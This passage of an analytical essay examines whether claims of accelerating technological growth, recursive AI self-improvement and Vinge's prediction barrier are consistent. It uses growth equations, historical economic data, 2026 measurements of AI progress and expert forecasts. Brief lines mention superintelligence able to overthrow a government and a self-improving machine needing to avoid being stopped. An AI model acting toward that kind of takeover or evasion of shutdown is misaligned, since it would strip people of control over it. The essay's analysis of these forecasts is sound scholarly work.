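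Kurzweil doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. In the reply that Sandberg quotes, he accepted one factor that grows in proportion to x and another that grows only with the logarithm of x. For example, he thought that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. Metcalfe's formula for the value of a network is n². As a network grows from a thousand users to a million, its value rises a millionfold by Metcalfe's formula and 2,000-fold by Kurzweil's.

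The internet example is an analogy, and Kurzweil gave no reason why knowledge should help research the way additional users help a network. He also tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because he thought infinite information was unlikely, an argument he repeated in his 2005 book.

### How close the two kinds of growth are

Moravec later worked out what happens on either side of Kurzweil's boundary. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, starts with growth only slightly faster than proportional, close to what Kurzweil had suggested:

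dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

If x starts at 1, the solution is

x(t) = exp(e^t − 1)

This is a double exponential, so x is finite at every date. Kurzweil's published model produces one with outside resources that grow on a fixed schedule, but in Moravec's equation only x drives its own growth. A closed loop of self-improvement can therefore produce the kind of curve that Kurzweil draws.

A slightly stronger feedback loop would make growth infinite in a finite time. In Moravec's original equation, the growth rate r is 1 + log x, which implies that dr/dt = r, so r itself grows exponentially. If he squares 1 + log x, the solution is x = exp[t/(1 − t)], which is infinite at t = 1. If he instead multiplies it by a logarithm of the logarithm, the result is a triple exponential, which stays finite. Moravec kept adding such factors and wondered about a limiting function "only infinitesimally away from triggering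 a singularity".

He also found a simple solution for exponents above 1. Writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n gives

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

x(t) = [n/(n − t)]^n

The value of x becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 corresponds to n = 1 and an exponent of 1.1 to n = 10. As n increases, the singularity occurs later, and in the limit the solution becomes the ordinary exponential e^t, which has no singularity.

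The table compares four growth laws with the same starting value and initial growth rate. If growth begins at 10 per cent a year, one unit of t is ten years.

| Growth law, dx/dt | x at t = 0.1 | x at t = 0.5 | x at t = 0.9 | Time to grow a millionfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 13.8 | never |
| x^1.1 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 7.5 | 10 |
| x(1 + log x) | 1.11 | 1.91 | 4.30 | 2.7 | never |
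| x² | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 1.0 | 1 |

At t = 0.1 the four values lie between 1.105 and 1.111, a difference of about half a per cent. Nobody measures technological progress that accurately. At t = 0.9 the largest value is four times the smallest, but by then the fastest curve is close to the time at which it becomes infinite.

The millionfold column is more surprising. The double exponential never becomes infinite, yet it reaches a million in about a third of the time taken by the curve with an exponent of 1.1, which does become infinite. So Kurzweil and Moravec's argument over infinity matters less than it seems. People living through a millionfold gain would care how many years it took, and they could learn little about that from whether the equation has a singularity much later.

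A long record of growth towards infinity doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue either. Several researchers fitted world population to the curve N = C/(T − t), which becomes infinite in the year T. Sandberg reports that the curve fitted well until about 1970, but that population has since departed from it.

Kurzweil's own model stays finite because it assumes that spending on computing grows at a fixed rate, however much people learn. Sandberg questioned this assumption. If resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, the result would again be Moravec's double exponential. But if they rose by just 7 per cent each time knowledge doubled, the growth exponent would be about 1.1, and a society that gets richer as it learns could easily raise its spending that much. To keep his curve finite, Kurzweil needs a reason why spending would not rise that fast, or a limit that takes effect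 later.

### Acceleration by steps

In Kurzweil's double exponential and Moravec's equations, growth speeds up continuously. Hanson found a different pattern in estimates of world economic output over the past two million years. In his analysis, which Sandberg summarises, output grew at a roughly constant rate for a long time, and then the growth rate quickly rose to a much higher level. The best fit combined three exponential periods, which appear to correspond to hunting, farming and industry.

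| Period | Time for the economy to double | Growth compared with the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times faster |

Each switch took less time than one doubling had taken in the period before. If another switch were as large as the last two, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days, and the switch would take less than about six years. Hanson thought it might come this century if each period lasts for a similar number of doublings. Two past switches are very little evidence for the size or date of a third, and estimates of Stone Age output are necessarily rough. Still, the stepwise curve fitted his data better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a definite date.

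If Hanson is right, the core version of the acceleration claim is true, since change is far faster today than it was 5,000 years ago. The strong version would be false, because a forecaster who extended the farming curve would have missed the industrial revolution. The next jump in growth could come from machine intelligence without a runaway. In another of Hanson's models, machines become cheap enough to replace workers, and because factories can make machines faster than people can raise children, the economy starts to double within months. The model doesn't assume that technological progress speeds up with the economy. Its machines do human work in general, and none of them has to design a better machine.

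Sandberg also describes a model of cities that combines runaways with steps. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so growth heads towards infinity until resources run short. If an innovation removes the constraint, growth heads towards infinity again; otherwise, a collapse follows. The average over many cycles could look like a smooth acceleration, although each cycle is a runaway that an innovation saved from collapse. But the cycles keep getting shorter, so eventually the innovations would have to arrive infinitely fast.

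### Smooth on one measure, abrupt on another

Modern AI should provide better evidence than the Stone Age economy, because researchers can test each new model. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in April 2026, compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to the results of earlier models and checked how well it predicted those of later ones, mainly over the following six months.

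Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale; an index of mathematical ability; and the time horizon devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Two straight lines fit these measures best, one for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times steeper and began with a jump.

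This looks more like one of Hanson's steps than a runaway, but Epoch AI found that several continuously accelerating curves also fit well, and it could not determine a growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

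The record of pretraining loss bends at a different point. This loss measures how poorly a language model, after its first stage of training, predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the figure in November 2026 for 13 of its models, tested on part of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range for this speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

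Loss and the Epoch index show abrupt progress at different times. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but the Epoch index sped up sharply during those years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, which scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. In early 2026, loss began to fall much faster, but METR found no matching break in the Epoch index or in its own capability index, Techkoll reports.

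Part of the explanation is that the two measures cover different stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code, so better practice can raise test scores without changing the loss. METR suggests that the break in 2026 also reflects differences in how well models use additional output to work on a problem, which affects the indexes but not the loss, though this is still a hypothesis. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the loss curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of test data.

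The choice of scale can create or hide a bend even on a single measure. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would seem to improve suddenly as its time horizon passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

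Progress looks most abrupt when measured by the number of problems solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. In mid-2025, the headline news had been that AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Such a burst of solutions is a real and important change in what machines can do, but it is compatible with steady growth in the underlying ability. Suppose that ability rises from zero by one point a year, and that all the famous problems require between 10 and 10.5 points. AI would solve none of them for ten years, then all of them within six months.

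### What the measurements cannot show about the loop

None of these records directly shows whether machines are causing the acceleration. To find out, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations.

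Two bloggers on LessWrong offer explanations that do not depend on a feedback loop. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, and Anthropic's may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later there. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that the loss curve bent at OpenAI because the company fixed a long-standing problem with pretraining and then applied two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power at once. That would produce a steep fall in loss that need not continue.

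Even if AI did cause the speed-up, a single doubling is not a runaway. Suppose research now makes a year's worth of progress in six months. At that speed, the next ten years will bring twenty years' worth. If each further year's worth instead takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1½ months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into one year. Someone who has measured only the first six months cannot tell which case applies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The measurements so far don't establish that it does.

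Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. More capable models must do more research work, that work must add to the total research effort, and the added effort must produce more capable models. He finds strong new evidence for the first link. The evidence on the second is that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled even though its training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the extreme view that extra research work is almost useless without extra computing power, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cap progress at several times today's pace. He also thinks effort now yields somewhat more progress than he had believed. Overall, he considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but says "it could still go either way".

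The most useful evidence would be a series of further speed-ups while computing power and the number of human researchers stayed the same. Extra researchers and new data centres could not then explain the speed-ups, and the loop would have to continue on its own. Longer historical trends can't replace this test because, as Sandberg notes, relying on them assumes that whatever causes the singularity has already been at work for a long time, which need not be true of a self-improvement loop.

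### Where the two claims conflict

The core versions of the two claims fit together easily. Technology could have fed on itself throughout history, and machines could later join and strengthen that process. Hanson's steps would be compatible with both claims. The claims also remain compatible if someone uses a smooth curve only to estimate when smarter-than-human machines will arrive.

The claims of acceleration and self-improvement don't conflict over infinity either. Kurzweil rejects it, Yudkowsky expects a runaway to stop at physical limits, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress is plausible. Both claims could be true even if the curve is smooth throughout, since Moravec's double exponential comes from a closed loop.

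The conflict arises when a forecaster fits the curve to data from human research and then keeps the same parameters after machines take over the research. In Kurzweil's formula, computing per dollar doubles about every four months in 2099. A hard takeoff, with doublings every few days, would contradict that, but a soft takeoff might not. If training runs and experiments limited effective compute to at most one doubling every three months, machines could improve themselves at roughly the pace Kurzweil expects late in the century, although he measures computing per dollar rather than effective compute.

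Kurzweil could avoid the conflict by saying that growth will follow some smooth curve whose parameters may change once machines do the research. But he could then no longer justify his date of 2045 for the Singularity. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029, so he can extend today's curves that far. Extending them to 2045 assumes that the machines won't change them in the intervening sixteen years.

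## Acceleration and the prediction barrier: can the date be forecast but not what follows?

A forecaster could avoid that assumption by following the curve only as far as the first superhuman machine and making no claims about later years. This would combine part of Kurzweil's claim with Vinge's, which is possible in principle because predicting when an event will happen does not require predicting its consequences. Expectant parents, for example, know to within a few weeks when their child will be born without knowing what the child will be doing at thirty.

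Someone can also foresee the consequences without foreseeing the date. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view of superintelligence, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the date is hard to predict. They note that when the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have added that the first would be ready in six years. But in a passage of the book quoted in *Book Review*, a post on GreaterWrong, they write that what would happen to everyone if somebody built superintelligence soon can be "an easy call".

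### Vinge's window

In his 1993 essay, Vinge used the trend in computer hardware to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Hardware had improved along "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and three of his four routes to superhuman intelligence depended on hardware. He concluded that it would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

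A hardware trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows how much hardware is enough. Vinge reported that participants disagreed about this at an August 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the largest computers might be too weak by a factor of ten billion.

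If computers doubled in power every 18 months, they would close a thousandfold gap in 15 years and a ten-billion-fold gap in 50. But Vinge doubted the trend would last long enough to close the larger gap. He thought engineers might then be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. In that case, computer power would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and the singularity might never come.

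His date therefore depends on a modest form of the acceleration claim, that hardware keeps improving until the event, and not on anything that happens afterwards. When he asked what would follow a month or two later, or a day or two, he wrote "I have only analogies to point to" and gave one, the rise of humankind. Even the date was approximate, and he expected the event to surprise people, perhaps including the researchers who caused it while adjusting a few parameters.

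In later years, Vinge still treated the date of the singularity and what would follow it as separate questions. In *The Technological Singularity*, the notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) repeated the window of 2005 to 2030 and said he still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. He then asked separately whether people had learned any more about the world that would follow.

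These positions are consistent. The goldfish argument is about following the thoughts of superhuman minds, and a forecast that stops when the first such mind appears doesn't require that.

### Steep curves are better for dates than for amounts

Acceleration makes some dates easier to forecast. In More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, a published exchange between the two men, Kurzweil remarks that his estimate of the brain's capacity could be wrong by orders of magnitude and his dates would move by only a few years. The reason is simple. If computing power doubles every d years, then misjudging the necessary power by a factor of k moves the date by

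Δt = d log₂ k

A thousandfold error in estimating the brain's computing power shifts the forecast date by ten years if available computing power doubles every year, but by just over three years if it doubles every four months.

The same steepness makes it harder to predict how much computing power there will be on a given date. If power doubles every d years, a forecaster whose timing is off by Δt years misjudges the amount by a factor of 2^(Δt/d). For a five-year error, that factor is 32 when power doubles every year, but 32,768 when it doubles every four months.

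Kurzweil's 2005 book puts all human brains together at about 10²⁶ calculations a second and forecasts machine intelligence trillions of trillions of times more powerful by the end of the century, which suggests roughly 10⁵⁰. But its epilogue gives the civilisation of 2099 a capacity of 10⁶⁰, ten billion times more. Even allowing for the looseness of "trillions of trillions", the gap is enormous, yet on a curve that doubles every four months it amounts to only eleven years of growth.

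### Kurzweil beyond the barrier

Both figures are forecasts for a time more than fifty years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. Yudkowsky objects to forecasts of this kind as attempts to outguess a superhuman mind. He illustrates the strong version of the prediction-barrier claim with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it would move, a person would have to play chess as well as it did.

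Kurzweil could answer that forecasting total computing power, unlike forecasting a chess move, doesn't require knowing the individual decisions behind it. A city can estimate next year's births without knowing which couples will have children. But such estimates work because people's habits change slowly. Computing power grew for a century because people wanted more of it and paid for it. To extend that growth to 2099, Kurzweil has to assume that superhuman minds will also want more computing power, and will prefer it to other uses of the same matter and energy.

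Some of his statements about the distant future avoid this difficulty. He estimates that the universe could support at most about 10⁹⁰ calculations a second, though he mentions theories that allow more. This is a physical limit, so it doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and even people who hold the strong version usually make an exception for the laws of physics.

His predictions about how superhuman minds will behave are much more open to doubt. In the chapter that The Kurzweil Library reproduces, he writes that these minds will seem to biological people like devoted servants, and that looking after those people will take only a trivial part of the minds' power. A growth curve provides no evidence for either prediction. He also says that the new intelligence will still represent human civilisation, which he considers the most important point. This claim is partly a matter of definition,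 because he counts machines as human if they derive from human designs.

### Reasoning about the inside of a black hole

In the same chapter, Kurzweil concedes that people may be unable to fully understand what lies beyond the Singularity's "event horizon", and gives this as one reason for the name. He has found it difficult, "although not impossible", to look beyond the horizon, but he thinks people can think abstractly enough to say something meaningful about life there.

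Kurzweil develops the comparison with black holes in the epilogue. Light cannot escape from inside the horizon, but black holes give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, which arises when pairs of particles form near the horizon and one falls in while the other escapes. He reports that, on current thinking, the escaping particles carry coded information about the inside. Physicists have also reached conclusions about black holes by reasoning, without visiting one. He argues that people can likewise reach useful conclusions about a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ calculations a second, even though he credits each human brain with only 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹.

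This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people can know only what they can observe, but it is less effective against Vinge. Physicists reason about black holes with a theory of gravity that they have tested on planets and starlight, and they have grounds for applying it beyond the horizon. Kurzweil relies instead on the law of accelerating returns, and all his evidence for it comes from biological evolution and human engineering. He has no signal from the future comparable to Hawking radiation. The dispute is over whether the law would also hold for superhuman minds.

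The black hole better fits another of Kurzweil's ideas, that history will seem to rupture only to "unenhanced biological humanity". According to general relativity, someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual on crossing the event horizon, which is a barrier only to people outside. Kurzweil likewise expects enhanced people to pass through the Singularity without experiencing a rupture. He told More that someone will be able to understand the changes at any time, although that someone may be a superintelligence. He later explained in *The Singularity is Nearer* that he uses the metaphor because people cannot comprehend so radical a shift "with our current level of intelligence". He added that they will improve their minds fast enough to adapt.

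Vinge's claim is about what people can forecast now, whereas Kurzweil describes what people will be able to follow when the time comes. Understanding something later does not help people forecast it now, just as a student who will understand calculus in three years cannot use it in tomorrow's exam. Kurzweil agrees with Vinge that unaided people will be unable to follow self-improving machines, but he thinks they can foresee a good deal without following them.

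That position is reasonable, but it leaves little of the prediction barrier. Even the mild version of Vinge's claim requires that superhuman minds make some present forecasting method fail. Kurzweil keeps Vinge's image but makes a different claim, because in his account his main method does not fail. He expects the law of accelerating returns to hold until intelligence has nearly saturated the matter and energy within its reach.

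Kurzweil also had a mathematical reason for rejecting a barrier. He told More that a "wall" would require infinite change, whereas his own curves produce only a "surge". But Vinge did not expect infinite change either. His barrier comes from the kind of mind that makes the discoveries, not from the speed of growth. Superhuman minds might improve technology by only 2 per cent a year, but in ways that no person could understand. Ordinary minds might also produce too many inventions for anyone to keep up with, even if anyone could understand each one.

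### How acceleration alone could shorten foresight

The second of those cases would also make forecasting harder, and More described a barrier of that sort. He suggested that as progress accelerates, people can see fewer years ahead, although the latest date they can see keeps moving forward. He thought this shifting horizon was compatible with a surge, which he expected. He also thought the resulting way of life would be largely, if not completely, incomprehensible to people today.

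The following calculation is the author's own illustration of a shifting horizon. Suppose that the rate of change doubles every decade from 2000, as Kurzweil says, and that a forecast remains useful until the world has gone through 20 years' worth of change at the 2000 rate. For someone forecasting s years after 2000, the forecast reaches h years ahead, where

∫ₛ^(s+h) 2^(t/10) dt = 20

h = 10 log₂[1 + (2 ln 2) × 2^(−s/10)]

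| Year of the forecast | How far ahead it reaches | Latest date it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12.5 years | mid-2012 |
| 2026 | 3.0 years | end of 2028 |
| 2030 | 2.3 years | early 2032 |
| 2045 | 0.9 years | late 2045 |
| 2100 | 7 days | January 2100 |

After the first few decades, the reach roughly halves every ten years. It never falls to zero, and nothing special happens in 2030 or 2045. Acceleration alone therefore produces a gradual barrier rather than a sudden one. The calculation doesn't assume a superhuman mind, so this barrier would exist even if people did all the inventing.

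If people improve along with their technology, so that the amount of change a forecaster can cope with also doubles every decade, the forecasting range stays at 12.5 years. This quantifies Kurzweil's view of adaptation. In 2045 an enhanced person would be able to forecast as far ahead as people could in 2000, while an unenhanced person could forecast less than a year ahead.

But the assumptions can't be quite right. Applied to 1900, they imply that a forecaster could see about 105 years ahead, but nobody in 1900 had a useful picture of the world of 2004. Either the world changed more in the twentieth century than Kurzweil's doubling rate implies, or forecasts fail for reasons other than the amount of change. The example shows only that acceleration could produce such a barrier.

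### How well can anyone date the event?

Vinge's combination of a date and a barrier is useful only if people can forecast the date at least roughly. Recent experience with AI is not encouraging. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a recurring survey in which the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these seven famous mathematical problems carries a prize of a million dollars. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, a year later.

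An early success doesn't refute a 60 per cent forecast, but AI also progressed faster than the same panel expected on a much shorter-term question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the experts expected over eight months was reported in less than three weeks.

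In both cases, the forecasters knew which achievement they were predicting but misjudged when it would come. Vinge expected the reverse, and both cases occurred before anyone had built a machine that surpasses people in every field.

Forecasts of larger milestones vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

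Other forecasters expect much faster progress. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brings together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel gives his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) and that of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

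| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050; 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
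| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | One in three within a year |

Some of this variation arises because the forecasts are for different events. For example, a laboratory could build a superhuman mind that was too expensive to meet the panel's definition of AGI. Some of it arises because people have changed their minds quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

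Neither explanation applies to Erdil and Kokotajlo, who were discussing the same event on the same day. Erdil traces their disagreement mainly to whether the software feedback loop, with a fixed supply of computing power, would continue through many orders of magnitude before stalling. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has the same difficulty in *My AI Opinions*. He can extend METR's time-horizon trend to human level, but he calls the extra speed from self-improvement "one of the biggest blank spots in my model" and doesn't think anyone else knows it either.

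Vinge could largely ignore this problem in 1993, because people were doing the research and would continue to for most of the period he was forecasting. Now that AI does a growing share of the work, the timing of the last stretch before the event may be the hardest to predict. The experts' range from 2039 to 2065 spans 26 years, about the same as Vinge's 25-year window. The comparison is loose because Vinge gave no probabilities, but 33 more years of data do not seem to have narrowed the uncertainty much.

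The panel was even vaguer about what would follow. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 per cent that it would rank with agriculture, and 11 per cent that it would rank with the rise of humans, which is the top of the scale and the analogy Vinge used. The scale measures how much the world would change but not in what way, so even someone who accepts the mild version of Vinge's claim can use it.

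Whether a forecaster can date the Singularity without describing what follows also depends on which event is being dated. Vinge's event is the creation of a superhuman mind, and people might recognise one without knowing what it would do next. Kurzweil's Singularity is a transformation of human life, so he can't date it without describing how people will live after machines have matched them. Someone who accepts Vinge's barrier can therefore use Kurzweil's curve to estimate when machines will reach human level, which Kurzweil puts at 2029. But his date of 2045 for the Singularity requires predicting events beyond that barrier.

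## Self-improvement and the prediction barrier: can anything be known about a runaway intelligence?

Good's intelligence explosion would take place almost entirely beyond Vinge's barrier, because it begins when machines become better than people at designing machines. Anyone who expects an explosion is therefore forecasting events in a world that already contains superhuman minds. Yudkowsky counted the strong versions of these two claims among those that tend to contradict each other, but he gave no argument for this pair.

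### The missing argument

According to the strong barrier claim, nobody can know in advance what happens after superhuman intelligence appears, except for what the laws of physics settle. Those laws don't settle whether intelligence will then rise far above the human level, since they also permit a machine that stops improving. So if the claim is true, nobody can know that a runaway will happen.

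The two claims are consistent, because intelligence could surge even if the prediction barrier is real. The problem arises only when one person asserts both. Someone who says "nobody can know what comes next, and what comes next is a runaway" is like someone who says "it is raining, but I have no idea whether it is". Both halves of the sentence may be true, but no speaker could have good grounds for asserting them together.

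Even a person who only suspects that the barrier is real has trouble assigning a probability to a runaway. Imagine that Clara gives the barrier a 50 per cent chance of being real, and considers a runaway 90 per cent likely if it is not. If there is a barrier, she has no basis for choosing any probability between 0 and 100 per cent. Her overall probability of a runaway could then be anything from 45 to 95 per cent.

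The barrier claim is weakened too, because the goldfish argument, its best-known support, depends on continued growth. That argument applies only to minds far above ours, and the first superhuman machine might be only slightly better than the best people. Those people could probably follow most of its work, much as a good graduate student follows a professor's. Anyone who expects the gap to widen until people are like goldfish is predicting that superhuman machines will keep improving, and the strong barrier rules out that prediction.

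### Exempting growth from the barrier

A defender of both claims could say that the barrier prevents people from predicting what the machines will do, but not how capable they will become. People might then know that machines will be a thousand times better at research than any human, without knowing what the machines will discover.

But growth in capability depends on what machines do. They have to work on improving machines, obtain the chips and electricity to do it, and avoid being stopped. A forecast of growth therefore includes a very general forecast of behaviour. Capability also can't be separated from results. If we call a surgeon highly capable, we expect most of her patients to recover. Likewise, if people could know that a machine will be extremely good at curing cancer, they could also know that it will probably cure cancer if it tries. Once the defender exempts capability and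 everything that follows from it, only the machine's particular steps remain unpredictable. That position is coherent but much weaker than absolute unpredictability.

The defender could instead place the barrier at the end of the runaway, so that people could foresee the runaway but not the world it leads to. The defender would then have to explain why forecasts would work for machines slightly above human level but fail for machines far above it. The widening gap between people and machines might explain this, but then forecasting would get worse gradually, and the arrival of the first superhuman mind would no longer mark the barrier.

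The exception for the laws of physics doesn't support the prediction of a runaway intelligence either, because those laws set limits without showing that anyone will reach them. The research group AI Impacts gives an example from pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. No intelligence, however advanced, could predict the ball's path much beyond that. People can know this about every future superintelligence without knowing whether there will be one. This limit on prediction also restricts what a superintelligence could achieve less than one might think, since a good player with flippers can keep a ball in play without predicting its next 12 bounces.

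Believers in a runaway do better to reject the strong barrier outright, as Yudkowsky later did. By the time the science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he had stopped using the word "Singularity", which he thought had acquired too many incompatible meanings. Yudkowsky argued that whether self-improvement cascades or fizzles depends on facts about algorithms, and that people can already find evidence about those facts. For example, he said that if the human level were a ceiling for machines that humans build, computer chess should have become much harder to improve beyond that level, but it had not. He added that human nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, and that brains use about a million times the theoretical minimum of energy per operation. He saw no reason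 to think that evolution had come closer to the limit with the brain's software than with its hardware.

The chess evidence is limited because people did most of the work of improving the programs, and because chess is a closed game in which a computer can check who won. The record shows that human ability is not a natural ceiling in chess, but not that each improvement in a machine would lead to more than one further improvement. It still counts against the strong barrier if it changes a reasonable person's estimate of the chance of a runaway even slightly, because then something people know today is evidence about events beyond the barrier.

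### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's 2007 argument for the strong barrier also uses chess. Unlike the goldfish argument, it doesn't require an enormous gap between minds. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, sets it out. A person who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't always predict its moves, at least without a computer's help.

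The argument is sound for complicated games, but it concerns moves, and the result of a game is much easier to predict. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are based on their past results. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage, D | Expected score of the stronger player |
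|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

A player rated 800 points higher should score about 99 out of a possible 100 points in a hundred games. The weaker player may still be unable to predict the stronger player's moves. Even if he could guess each move correctly half the time, his chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, then a recent world champion, is better at chess than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess that either man would play the best move Yudkowsky himself could find. His belief that Kasparov is better was therefore a prediction about how their games would end. He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend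 in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn, and needn't know where the journey starts, but can be confident of arriving at the airport.

The airport forecast can be right even if we guess the turns wrong, because the driver chooses each turn in order to reach the airport. If a road is closed, he takes another. Most forecasts don't work this way. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be in ten years calculates its path step by step, and an error along the way makes the answer wrong.

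A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Expected Creative Surprises* objected that an opponent that moves at random is just as hard to predict, and that one can be just as confident that it will lose. The objection is correct, so unpredictable moves alone are not a sign of intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* deals with this by imagining a player called RandomBlue. At each turn, a person estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The person's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players. But if Deep Blue makes a move the person considered very unlikely, the person has probably missed something and should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

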